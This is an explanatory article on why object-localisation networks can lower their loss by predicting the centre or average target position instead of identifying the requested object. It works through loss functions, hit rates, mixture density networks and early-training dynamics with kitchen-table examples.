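# Positional shortcuts in object localisation: why a network can lower its loss by predicting the centre of the scene

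## What is a positional shortcut in object localisation?

Object localisation is the task of reporting where a particular object is in an image. Suppose a camera hangs above a kitchen table with a red mug, a blue mug, a bowl, a loaf and a lime on it. A neural network receives the image and the words "the red mug", and must return two numbers: how far across the image the mug is, and how far down. Robots depend on such positions to follow commands. *PointArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that point at things, gives the example "pick up the red cup next to the bowl", which a robot arm can't do until the words have been converted into a position.

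A positional shortcut is a way of producing the two numbers without finding the mug. If the requested object is near the middle of the table in most training pictures, a point near the middle is a tolerable answer to almost any request. A network can learn to give that answer without learning what a mug looks like.

### Locating objects and identifying the target

The request involves two tasks. Locating means finding the objects on the table and working out exactly where each one sits. Identification means working out which of the visible objects the words refer to. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025), a survey of models that handle pictures and text together, includes both in its definition of the skill, "localise and identify". In practice, a network can do one well and fail at the other. If it answers with the exact centre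 of the blue mug when asked for the red one, it has located an object perfectly but identified the wrong one. If its answer falls on the tablecloth a finger's width from the red mug, it has probably identified the right object but located it badly.

The difficulty of identifying an object depends on what else is on the table. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of objects described in words, defines a distractor as another object of the target's category. A hard distractor fits only part of the description. For "the red mug with the chipped handle", a blue mug is a distractor, and a second red mug with an intact handle is harder to rule out because its colour also matches. Without those two mugs, the word "mug" is enough to identify the target. If the target is the only object, the network needs no words at all, so pictures with a single object cannot test identification.

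Some benchmarks sort wrong answers in this way. *UHR-Micro* (2026), which asks models to find very small objects in overhead images of the Earth, separates four kinds of misplaced box: on the right object but imprecise, on a different object of the same category, on an object of another category, and on nothing labelled. *CrossProjection* (2026), a benchmark on views of buildings, distinguishes a box on the wrong door or window from a box on the right one with the wrong extent. These categories are useful, but they are not enough to identify a positional shortcut. A network that always predicts the middle of the table will mostly hit bare wood, and sometimes a bowl or the mug, depending on where the objects are. But bare wood is also where the box will land when a network does search for the target and the target is too small to make out.

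### How a network learns to give coordinates

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. During training, a program feeds the network pictures for which people have already marked the right answer, measures how wrong each output is, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. The measure of wrongness is the loss. In the account of *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, a loss is usually a non-negative number that reaches zero for a perfect prediction, and training looks for the weights with the lowest total over all the examples. The commonest choice for numerical outputs is squared error. If the mug is at (x, y) and the network answers (a, b), the squared error is

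(a − x)² + (b − y)²

so that doubling the miss quadruples the loss. There is nothing about mugs in the formula. An answer ten centimetres from the red mug costs the same whether it lies on the blue mug or on the tablecloth.

Coordinate regression means training a network to output positions under a loss that grows with distance from the true position. In *Numerical Coordinate Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Nibali, He and colleagues (2018) use the term for predicting the coordinates of a fixed number of points in an image, and they compare several designs. The last layer of the network can output the two coordinates directly. Alternatively, the network can produce a heatmap, a grid over the image with a score for every location, and a further step converts the heatmap into a position. That step can pick the highest-scoring location, or it can average all locations weighted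 by their scores, which is called soft-argmax. Unlike picking the highest-scoring location, averaging allows a distance loss to train the whole network end to end.

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, mostly write coordinates as ordinary digits or as special symbols for positions on a grid. Many tasks require a bounding box instead of a point. A bounding box is an upright rectangle around the object, given by four numbers.

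Models usually have to give an answer, whatever the output format. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a robotics test, requires models to always return exactly one point, choosing the most likely object if several are plausible. A network that outputs only two coordinates has no way to abstain. When the image and text don't determine where the target is, something else must determine the coordinates, and an obvious candidate is what the network has learned about where targets usually are.

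### Distance errors and hit rates

Researchers judge a trained network on a test set of marked pictures that they kept out of training. They can score it by distance error, the average distance between its answers and the true positions, or by hit rate, the share of answers that pass a yes-or-no rule. In *PointArena*, a point passes if it lies inside the outline of the target. *STUNet-Fusion* (2026), which tracks the tip of a needle in ultrasound video, reports both the average distance and the share of answers within 2 millimetres of the true position. For boxes, the rule usually uses intersection over union. *FORUM* (2026), a paper on finding objects from descriptions, defines this in the standard way as the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. An answer passes if the ratio reaches a set threshold, often one half. Two boxes of equal size have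 a ratio of exactly one half when one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width.

Distance errors and hit rates can rank two networks in opposite orders, and a small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Google's *Spatial reasoning*, a guide to its Gemini Robotics ER models, lists the positions of ten household objects in one picture, on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction. We can treat those positions as correct and ask two imaginary networks to locate each object in turn.

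The first network ignores both the picture and the request, and always answers with the average of the ten positions, 501 across and 424 down. Its average miss is about 205 units. The second network locates all ten objects exactly but can't match names to objects, so it picks one at random every time. Its average miss is about 281 units, so the first network does better by distance error. The ranking reverses if an answer counts as a hit only when it is within 40 units of the target. The second network then scores 10 percent because it picks the right object one time in ten, while the first scores zero because even the object nearest to its constant answer, a small banana, is 48 units away.

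A network that always predicts the average position, without identifying the object, misses by 205 units, about a fifth of the picture's width. This error could be mistaken for that of a mediocre network that is still improving. Training can plausibly lead to this prediction because, under squared error, the average position is the constant guess with the lowest average loss over the training set.

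### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the wider phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, laboratory rats appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly, but they were actually smelling the paint.

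Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from other decision rules by which tests each rule passes. Some rules fail even on the training pictures. Overfitted rules work on the training pictures but fail on new ones of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures, where the intended rule still works.

In their toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules would work on these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. A simple network trained on them went by location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the argument by three of the same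 authors, adds that there was no reason to expect anything else, because shape and location solved the training task equally well and only the people who set the task preferred shape.

In the kitchen table example, the network might learn to answer with the middle, with the mug nearest the middle, or with the red mug. If the red mug is usually the central one, all three rules earn a reasonable distance score on typical pictures. The problem is worse here than in the stars and moons example, where location is only a clue to the category and the network still has to use the picture to find the location. In coordinate regression, the location is the answer, so a network that has learned the usual position can output it without using the picture.

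The rule of choosing the mug nearest the middle also deserves some suspicion, because its answers land on real mugs and so look good. The network has learned to locate objects, and even to recognise mugs, and it uses position only to choose between candidates. So a network can rely partly on position even when its answers look precise.

A network takes a positional shortcut when it uses a positional prior instead of identifying the target. A positional prior is the information a network has about likely object positions before it processes a particular image. Combining this prior with evidence from the image can improve a prediction. For example, if a mug is half hidden in a kitchen, the fact that mugs are often on worktops can help the network find it.

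### Skewed data, a skewed model and a score that hides the difference

The term "centre bias" is often used for different facts that need separate evidence. One is that objects tend to appear near the middle of photographs. Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, attribute this to people's habit of turning to look directly at what matters, because the eye sees fine detail only in a small central region, and to their preference for pictures with a central subject. This pattern exists whether or not anyone trains a network on the photographs.

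That crowding is a bias in the data, which is separate from any bias in the network. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), a study of models that match pictures with captions, borrows this distinction from research on human vision. People's gaze lands near the middle of a picture partly because photographers put the interesting things there, which corresponds to centre bias of the data, and partly because viewers tend to start in the middle regardless, which corresponds to centre bias of the model.

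A skew in the data does not prove that a network is biased towards the middle of the scene, nor does a biased network prove that its current data are skewed. A network may learn from heavily skewed pictures and still find the target wherever it is. It may also carry a pull towards the middle from earlier training into a task where positions are evenly spread. If the targets in a test set cluster in the middle, predictions that cluster there are not evidence of bias, because a network that found every target would produce the same cluster. The evidence has to come from targets in unusual positions, where a biased network's predictions would stay too close to the middle.

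A test score may not reveal a positional shortcut. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that progress on the training set tends to carry over to the whole range of cases to the extent that the training set represents that range. Researchers commonly make a test set by splitting one collection of pictures at random, so the training and test sets have the same skew. If the red mug stands in the middle of the table in nearly all the pictures, a network that finds the mug and a network that always predicts the middle can get similar scores on that test set. Their scores would differ on pictures where the target is deliberately placed in different positions from those in training.

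### The typical position need not be the centre

*Corner Cases* (2025), a study of the photograph collection ImageNet, uses "positional" and "center" as synonyms because most of the collection's objects are in the middle. That is reasonable for ImageNet but would be misleading as a general habit, since a network can learn any regularity in the positions it trains on. The stars and moons, for example, were in corners. Nibali and colleagues imagine a training set whose targets are all in the left half of the image, and a robot that fetches jars from a shelf would see nearly all its targets in one horizontal band.

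Positions can also form several clusters. Suppose the mug is always at the left or right end of the table, equally often. A network that minimises squared error without identifying anything will predict the average position, which is the middle of the table, even though the mug is never there. A network that takes the highest point of a heatmap as its prediction is more likely to predict one of the two ends, and to be right about half the time.

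The usual position may also depend on the object requested. If mugs tend to be by the sink and keys by the door, a network can learn one position for each word without using the picture. Its answers would still change sensibly with the request, so a test that varied only the words would not detect the shortcut.

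## Why does predicting the centre lower the loss?

The best constant guess is the single position with the lowest average loss over the training set. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls it the optimal constant solution. That position depends on the loss and may not be the centre of the scene.

### The best constant guess under each loss

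Suppose the red mug stood 10, 12, 14, 30, 70, 80 and 99 centimetres from the left end of the table in seven training pictures. We ignore the table's depth, so the network predicts only this distance.

Under squared error, the best constant guess is the mean, 45 centimetres. To see why, write each miss as the gap between the guess and the mean plus the gap between the mean and the mug. Squaring that sum and averaging over the pictures removes the cross term, because the gaps between the mean and the mugs add up to zero. What remains is

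average squared error = V + (guess − mean)²

where V is the position spread, the average squared distance of the targets from their mean. No fixed answer can reduce V, so the best one sets the other term to zero. The same holds for outputs with any number of coordinates, as Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, note.

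Absolute error counts every centimetre equally, however large the miss. Moving the guess a centimetre to the right reduces the error by a centimetre for each mug on its right and adds a centimetre for each mug on its left. The total error is therefore lowest when there are equally many mugs on both sides, which happens at the median, 30 centimetres. With two coordinates, the loss adds the horizontal and vertical errors, so the best guess for each coordinate is its own median. Current models still train with this loss. *Jag* (2026), a compact vision-language model that outputs a box directly, sums the absolute errors of the four box numbers and adds a term for how well the predicted and true boxes overlap. The overlap term will shift the best constant guess somewhat.

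The main term in the loss that Nibali and colleagues use is straight-line distance. In two dimensions, the best guess under this loss is the geometric median, which can differ from both the mean and the coordinate-wise median. Each target pulls the guess towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is, and the geometric median is where the pulls cancel. If a mug has stood once in each of three corners of a table one metre square, the coordinate-wise median is the middle one of those three corners. The geometric median is 21 centimetres from each of the two edges that meet at that corner, and the mean is 33 centimetres from each.

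A hit rate treats all errors larger than the tolerance the same, so the best constant guess is the middle of the region of the allowed size that contains the most targets. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives this result for predicting a single number, and also gives the mean as the best guess for squared error and the median for absolute error. For the seven mugs and a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the best guess is 12 centimetres.

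| Constant guess | Average squared error (cm²) | Average absolute error (cm) | Mugs within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm (mean) | 1181 | 32.6 | 0 of 7 |
| 30 cm (median) | 1406 | 30.4 | 1 of 7 |
| 12 cm (densest region) | 2270 | 33.6 | 3 of 7 |

Each of the three guesses is best in only one column, and the mean is 15 centimetres from the nearest mug. When targets cluster symmetrically around the middle of the scene, as they roughly do in many photograph collections, all four rules select the centre.

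### What an uncertain network should answer

A trained network can use the picture and the words as well as past positions, but the same arithmetic applies to whatever remains uncertain. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, splits the average squared error into two parts. One is the squared gap between the network's output and the conditional mean, which is the average of the target's possible positions, weighted by their probability given the input. The other is the spread of the targets around that mean. Training can change only the gap, so a flexible network with enough data will approach the conditional mean.

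Suppose the network has located both mugs but has not determined which one is red. If the two are equally likely, its best prediction under squared error is the point halfway between them, on bare tablecloth. If the left mug is red with 70 percent probability, the best prediction lies 70 percent of the way from the right mug to the left one. The best constant guess is the limiting case, in which the network has extracted nothing from its input. A network that uses only the words is just short of that limit and predicts one average position for each word.

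Bishop uses a two-joint robot arm to show how bad an average of correct answers can be. The network receives the point the hand should reach and must output the two joint angles. Many points can be reached with the elbow either up or down, and averaging the two elbow angles always gives a straight arm. Bishop trained ordinary networks of several sizes on 1,000 examples with squared error, and all of them performed about equally badly. Where both elbow positions were possible, the network stretched the arm out straight and the hand overshot to the edge of its reach. The best network had a typical positioning error of 0.0578, for an arm of total length 1. A network that could represent both solutions reduced the error to 0.0053.

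The problem remains when a network predicts both a mean and a standard deviation and is trained on the likelihood of the true position under that normal distribution. Kang and colleagues also derive the best constant prediction for this loss, and its mean is again the average of the training targets. The network still predicts a position on the tablecloth between the mugs, but now with a large uncertainty.

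### When naming an object beats the centre

A simple model shows how often a network must choose the right object before choosing one gives a lower loss than predicting the centre. The figures from here on are illustrative calculations, not measurements. In the model, the scene is a unit square, and each object's position is uniformly random and independent of the others.

Positions along one side of the square have a variance of 1/12. Adding the variances of the two coordinates gives V = 1/6, so a network that always predicts the centre has an average squared error of 0.167. A network that predicts a random point has twice that error, 0.333, because the guess and the target vary independently and their variances add. The ratio is smaller when error is measured as plain distance. The average distance is 0.383 from the centre to a random point (MathWorld, *Square Point Picking*) and 0.521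 between two random points (MathWorld, *Square Line Picking*).

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), a paper on restoring degraded images, contains a general version of the factor of two under squared error. The restoration with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the degraded image, and it tends to look blurred. Drawing one of those originals at random gives a realistic image, but exactly doubles the expected squared error. The same doubling occurs when a network points at a plausible mug instead of the space between the mugs.

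Now let the network name an object and report its exact position. With probability p, it names the right object and the error is zero. Otherwise it names an unrelated object, which is no closer to the target than a random point, and the error averages 2V. Its overall cost is

2V(1 − p)

Predicting the centre gives an average squared error of V, so predicting an object's position is better only if the probability p of choosing the right object exceeds one half. A network that chooses the right object 40 percent of the time, and locates objects with perfect precision, has an average squared error of 0.2 and would lower its loss by ignoring the picture and predicting the centre. If the loss is plain distance instead, the average error from choosing an object is 0.521(1 − p), which is lower than the error from predicting the centre once p exceeds about 27 percent. The threshold is higher for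 squared error because a wrong object is often far away, and squaring inflates large misses.

These thresholds assume that objects are placed independently of each other. If photographers frame objects in tight groups, a wrong object is closer to the target. If its average squared distance is 1.5V instead of 2V, the threshold under squared error drops to one third. If objects are spread out evenly, a wrong object is further away and the threshold rises. In the picture of ten household objects from Google's guide, the wrong objects are on average about 312 units from the target, and the constant guess misses by 205. A network would have to pick the right object about 34 percent of the time to beat that constant in plain distance. The figure is above 27 percent partly because the constant is the average of those same ten positions and so fits them unusually well. In some cases on real benchmarks,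 a fixed midpoint also beats a trained model.

### The best blend of centre and object

The network does not have to choose between the centre and the object. It can start at the centre and move part of the way towards the object it has named. If it moves a fraction f of the way, its average squared error is

V(1 − 2pf + f²)

The term 2pf is the benefit of moving towards an object that is the target with probability p. The term f² is the cost of leaving the centre at all, which the network pays whether or not the object is the right one. The cost is lowest when f equals p, and it is then

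V(1 − p²)

So a network that is right 30 percent of the time should predict a point 30 percent of the way from the centre to its guess. The table gives the losses as multiples of V.

| Probability of naming the right object | Stay at the centre | Go to the named object | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
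| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Let p be the probability that the network picks the right object. For every p between 0 and 1, blending the centre with the position of the picked object gives a lower loss than predicting either one alone, so predictions cluster around the centre. When p is one half, every prediction lies halfway between the centre and some object. The targets are spread over the whole square, but the predictions all fall within a central square with a quarter of the area. A network can therefore show centre bias even though it uses every picture and identifies the right object half the time.

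By the same formula, raising p from 0 to 0.1 lowers the best achievable loss by only 1 percent of V, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 17 percent of V. A network that has just started to connect the word "red" with red things therefore hardly reduces its squared error as long as it is usually wrong.

So far, p has been the same for every picture. Suppose instead that p is 1 in half the pictures and 0 in the other half, and that the network can distinguish the two kinds. It then minimises its loss by predicting the exact target in the first kind and the centre in the second. Its average loss is 0.5V, compared with 0.75V for a network with p = 0.5 in every picture, although both would name the right object equally often. Half of its predictions would be on their targets and the other half at the centre, rather than all being shrunk evenly towards the centre.

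### Several equally likely candidates

The blend uses the position of only one object. A network that has found all the candidates but cannot choose between them can do better by averaging their positions. Take k candidates, equally likely to be the target and independently placed. The target is one of the k points in the average, so it pulls the average slightly towards itself, and the expected squared error comes to

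V(1 − 1/k)

Picking one candidate at random is wrong in a fraction (1 − 1/k) of cases, each at an average cost of 2V, which gives

2V(1 − 1/k)

Predicting the mean position of the candidates gives half the average squared error of picking one, however many candidates there are. With two mugs in the unit square, the midpoint has an average squared error of 0.083. Picking one mug has an error of 0.167, the same as always predicting the centre of the square. With four mugs, the error is 0.125 for the mean position and 0.250 for picking one, so picking is clearly worse than predicting the centre.

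As the number of candidates grows, their average position moves closer to the centre of the scene. With ten candidates, predicting the average gives a loss of 0.9V, and the average is seldom far from the centre. So in a crowded scene, a network that locates every object but can't tell which one the words refer to may give nearly the same answer as a network that locates none.

### A hit rate reverses the preference

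Suppose an answer counts as correct if it lies within 0.1 of the target. A constant guess at the centre is correct when the target falls inside a circle of that radius around the centre, which covers about 3 percent of the square. Picking one of four candidates at random is correct about 27 percent of the time, slightly more than 25 percent because a wrong object is sometimes within 0.1 of the right one.

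| Strategy with four candidates | Average squared error | Answers within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the centre of the square | 0.167 | 3% |
| Average the four candidates | 0.125 | 6% |
| Pick one candidate at random | 0.250 | 27% |

The strategy with the highest squared error also has by far the most hits. Plain distance falls between these two measures here, with nearly equal errors for picking one of four candidates (0.391) and predicting the centre (0.383).

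Hedging can still raise the hit rate if the candidates are close together. The midpoint between two mugs 0.15 apart is 0.075 from each, within the tolerance of 0.1, so it counts as correct whichever mug is the target. If the candidates are more than 0.2 apart, no answer is close enough to both, and the best strategy is to choose the more likely one.

Researchers cannot simply train on the hit rate, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of hits unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. They commonly train with a distance loss and then report the hit rate, so a network can come close to the lowest possible loss and still get very few hits.

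Gneiting shows that such a mismatch can also make an uninformed predictor look skilful. In the simulation, three forecasters predict a highly volatile asset price 100,000 times. One knows the process that generates the prices and always forecasts the true conditional mean. Another forecasts 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the constant forecast has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the best forecast under absolute error is the conditional median, and an informed forecaster who switches to it scores 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should either announce the score in advance or specify which summary they want, such as the mean or the median. In object localisation, if a network has a larger distance error than a constant prediction, that error alone cannot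 show whether the network lacks information or gives the wrong summary of the information it has.

### Losses that allow several answers

When a network can output only one position, it minimises its expected squared error by choosing a point between two candidate mugs. Other designs let it put some probability on each mug, commonly by dividing the picture into cells and training the network to classify which cells contain the target. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) uses a 24 by 24 grid and assigns each cell a share of the training target in proportion to how much of the true box it contains. The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives high probability to the cells that contain the target. If the two mugs are equally likely to be the target, the best output gives half the probability to each and none to the tablecloth between them.

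Having the network predict a grid cell does not remove the positional shortcut, however. Kang and colleagues show that under cross-entropy the best constant prediction matches the frequencies of the training labels. For a grid, this is a map of how often targets appeared in each cell. If a further step picks the highest point of that map, the network predicts the most common position instead of the average one.

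The network's map also has to be converted into a single answer, and the earlier problem can return at that step. In *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?*, the box spans the shortest stretch of cells, horizontally and then vertically, that contains at least 80 percent of the probability. This works well when the probability is concentrated on one object. But if half of it is on a mug at the left end of the table and half on a mug at the right end, any stretch containing 80 percent must include part of both. The box would then cover most of the table, with its middle about halfway between the mugs.

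Heatmaps trained with a squared error on every pixel avoid the midpoint for a slightly different reason. The averaging applies to brightness, not position, so the conditional mean of two heatmaps, each with a bright spot on a different mug, is a heatmap with a fainter spot on both mugs. Nibali and colleagues point out that the pixel error can improve while the predicted position gets worse. A heatmap that matches the ideal one almost perfectly, but has its brightest pixel in the wrong place, has a lower pixel error than a heatmap with a single bright pixel in exactly the right place.

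Grids also limit precision, because a network that answers with the middle of a cell cannot indicate where in the cell the target is. With 24 cells per side, this rounding causes an average error of about 0.016 in the unit square, which is small compared with the error from choosing the wrong object. The rounding error is larger on coarser grids. When Nibali and colleagues compared reading off the brightest pixel with taking a weighted average of the heatmap, the weighted average did 90.5 percent better on grids of 7 by 7 but only 2 percent better on grids of 56 by 56.

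Vision-language models that write coordinates as text also classify, since they choose each number from a fixed vocabulary. *ExpVG* (2025), a study of design choices in such models, notes that they usually train with cross-entropy on a single correct label. The loss then depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct number, not on whether the rest went to a neighbouring number or to one at the far side of the picture. This removes the incentive to answer with a midpoint, but it also means that the loss doesn't penalise a distant error more than a near one. *ExpVG* considers a remedy from human pose estimation, which replaces the single correct label with a bell curve around it. Two candidates then produce two overlapping curves, which have separate peaks if the candidates are more than two standard deviations apart and otherwise merge into one peak at the midpoint.

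Writing coordinates one after another has another advantage for ambiguous requests. Once the model has written a left edge that belongs to the left mug, it can choose the remaining numbers to match that mug. A model that chose each coordinate separately could combine the horizontal position of one mug with the vertical position of the other. Writing coordinates in sequence is slower, however, because each number requires another pass through the network. *Jag* avoids this by producing the whole box in a single pass. *LOCUS* (2026) combines the two approaches by drafting a box with a direct prediction, then checking it against the coordinates the model would have written. It matches *Jag* when a hit requires an overlap of 0.5 and beats it by 4.52 percentage points when a hit requires 0.9. If the direct predictions were often midpoints between separate objects, they should have done clearly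 worse at the looser threshold too. On these benchmarks, the remaining weakness of direct prediction seems to be placing the edges exactly, rather than predicting midpoints between objects.

A mixture density network, which Bishop introduced, keeps continuous coordinates and outputs several bell curves instead of one position. Each curve has a centre, a width and a weight, which makes four numbers per curve when there are two coordinates. The weights add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the combined probability density at the true position, so it is low when at least one curve with a reasonable weight is close to the target. For the two mugs, the network can put one curve on each and give both a weight of one half. If one mug becomes more likely to be the target, the network can raise the weight of its curve without moving either centre.

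The user then has to get one position from the curves. Averaging their centres by weight gives the conditional mean again, which is a point on the tablecloth. Taking the centre of the curve with the largest weight gives the position of one of the mugs. This choice made almost no difference in *Deep Mixture Density Network for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019), where a detector with eight curves scored 87.7 with averaging and 87.8 with the most probable curve. This is probably because the curves in that system describe alternative boxes for the same partly hidden object, so their centres are close together. The choice should matter far more when the curves are on different objects.

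Mixture density networks are also harder to train. Someone has to choose the number of curves, and there should be at least one for each separate answer that can occur, although Bishop found that a few extra did little harm. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (Makansi, Ilg and colleagues, 2019) reports unstable training and mode collapse, in which the network stops using most of its curves. *Learning in an Uncertain World* (Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues, 2016) reports numerical problems when the output had many dimensions.

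Both groups use a simpler method, in which the network outputs several positions and the loss counts mainly the one closest to the target. Each guess then settles at the average of the targets closest to it. But a guess that starts far from all the targets is never the closest, so it never improves. To prevent this, Rupprecht and colleagues give the other guesses a small share of the loss, 5 percent in their experiments. The spread of the guesses is also informative. In their tests on human poses, the guesses for an ankle were further apart when it was hidden than when it was visible.

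When a network makes several guesses and only the closest counts towards the loss, a low loss is weak evidence that the network has identified the object. Suppose the object is equally likely to be anywhere in the unit square. A network that never uses the picture can place four fixed guesses at the centres of the four quarters, and the closest will have an average squared error of 1/24, a quarter of the error from a single guess at the centre. But a robot arm can reach for only one of the four points, and the network can't determine which one is closest to the object without using the picture.

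## When in training does a network guess the centre, and when does it return to that guess?

The loss favours the best constant guess whenever a network can get little other information from its input. The network can end up predicting the average training position at three stages, for different reasons. At the start of training, it can't use the picture at all. Later, training may stall before the network connects the words to the objects. After training, it may receive pictures so unfamiliar that what it learned no longer works.

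### The average comes first

In many networks that output coordinates, the earlier layers compute numbers from the picture, called features. The last layer multiplies these features by weights and adds a bias term, an adjustable number that is the same for every picture. Despite its name, the bias term is unrelated to centre bias.

The seven mugs were on average 45 centimetres from the left end of the table. Under squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to the bias is twice the average of output minus target. If the weights start so close to zero that the network outputs 0 for every picture, this slope is −90. Each training step multiplies the slope by a learning rate and moves the bias by that amount in the opposite direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the bias from 0 to 9 centimetres. Every later step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the bias reaches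 about 40 centimetres after ten steps and 44.5 after twenty. By then the average squared error has dropped from 3206 to 1181 without the network using anything in the pictures.

Real learning rates are often much smaller, but the bias still has an advantage over the weights because, at the start, all seven mugs push it in the same direction. The slope for a weight is the error multiplied by that weight's feature, averaged over the pictures, and an untrained network's features are only loosely related to the mug's position. Once the bias reaches 45, the mugs on the left and right push it equally hard in opposite directions. From then on, the network can lower the loss only by using features that differ from picture to picture.

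People who train networks know this pattern. *Building makemore Part 3*, a set of notes on training small networks, quotes advice from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to set the final bias to the mean of the targets before training. Otherwise, in the first few iterations the network is "basically just learning the bias". Setting the bias this way saves time, but it also means the network starts from the best constant guess.

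Rubruck and colleagues proved a related result for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no non-linear steps between them. Exact equations describe how these networks learn. The correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data can be split into pairings, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. The singular value of a pairing measures its strength. When the weights start small, the network learns each pairing along an S-shaped curve, in a time roughly inversely proportional to its singular value. If one pairing is five times as strong as another and both start at 0.1 percent of their final size, the weaker one is still at 0.4 percent when the network has half learned the stronger one.

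A bias term in the first layer is equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1. Every example shares this input, so it strengthens the pairing between the average input and the average output. Rubruck and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, this pairing has the largest singular value, so the network learns the average output first. The output bias acts even sooner, because no small weights come after it to scale down its effect.

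They also looked for this stage in small convolutional networks, a standard design for images. The networks had to assign several labels to each handwritten digit, and some labels applied to many digits. Early in training, the outputs changed over time but stayed nearly the same for every image. They moved close to the best constant guess, and the networks learned to tell the digits apart only afterwards. The results were similar for small photographs of objects and for 40 attributes of faces.

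Convolutional networks went through this stage even without bias terms, because ordinary images have enough in common for the shared part to act like a constant input. When Rubruck and colleagues put each class of digit in its own part of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped, the stage disappeared. Pictures from a fixed camera above one table are alike in nearly everything except the objects, so a network trained on them should be especially likely to learn the average position first.

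People made a similar error. Ten volunteers spent three days learning which three plants went with each of eight planets. At first they too often chose plants that belonged to many planets, even for planets where those plants were wrong. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, made the same error. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without it, so the error isn't inevitable on this task. The comparison between people and networks is only qualitative, and the experiment can't show whether the human error came from similarities between the planets or from something like a built-in bias term.

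### Why training can stall there

After learning the average, the network can reduce its loss only by responding to differences between pictures. In the model from the previous section, its prediction lies a fraction f of the way from the centre to an object that is the right one with probability p. Its loss is V(1 − 2pf + f²), which is lowest when f = p, as before. For a given f, raising p by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.2fV, which is 0.1V if f is 0.5 but only 0.004V if f is 0.02.

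When a network can't yet find objects, p and f are both close to zero. Improving identification barely lowers the loss because the output hardly depends on it, and making the output depend on it more has little benefit because the identification is nearly always wrong. The network is near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is lower in some nearby directions. Training moves away from this point slowly, then speeds up because an increase in either p or f makes increasing the other more useful. The loss curve therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops. If training ends before the drop, the network still predicts the average position.

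*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists movement from one saddle point to the next among the proposed causes of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions before complex ones, or instead of them. Always predicting the average position is a constant function, which is about as simple as a function can be. The next simplest function may also fall well short of identifying the object. In earlier experiments summarised in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a linear classifier could account for most of what a network had learned early in training. A network that locates objects might similarly go from predicting the average position to using a crude rule, such as shifting its guess towards the more cluttered side of the table.

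The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total length to minimise is that of the rule's description plus a description of whatever the rule fails to predict. A complex rule is worthwhile only if it shortens the second description by more than it lengthens the first. As the training set grew, networks in the paper's partly synthetic benchmark switched from shortcuts to complex features in the order this account predicts.

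Skewed positions could delay the switch. In an invented example, the table is divided into 100 equal cells, and a rule for finding the mug takes 30,000 more bits to describe than a constant. If the mug is equally likely to be in any cell, the rule saves 6.6 bits per picture and makes up for its longer description after about 4,500 pictures. If the mug is always in the middle 25 cells, and equally likely to be in each, the rule saves only 4.6 bits per picture and needs about 6,500 pictures.

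### What happens during a plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while their loss is flat. In the main task, the network received 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, with the sums wrapping around at 17. The networks soon learned to copy the first number, but they mostly repeated themselves after that. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 percent of the outputs were the same as the next one, and the internal features at different positions had become almost parallel.

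The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, yet attention was already shifting towards the right numbers. Gopalani and Hu then intervened on attention and found that learning where to look was the slow part of training. When they multiplied attention to the right numbers by ten from the start, training converged faster, and when they reduced it, the plateau lasted longer. Networks that started with fully trained attention had no significant plateau, but starting with the other parts fully trained did not help.

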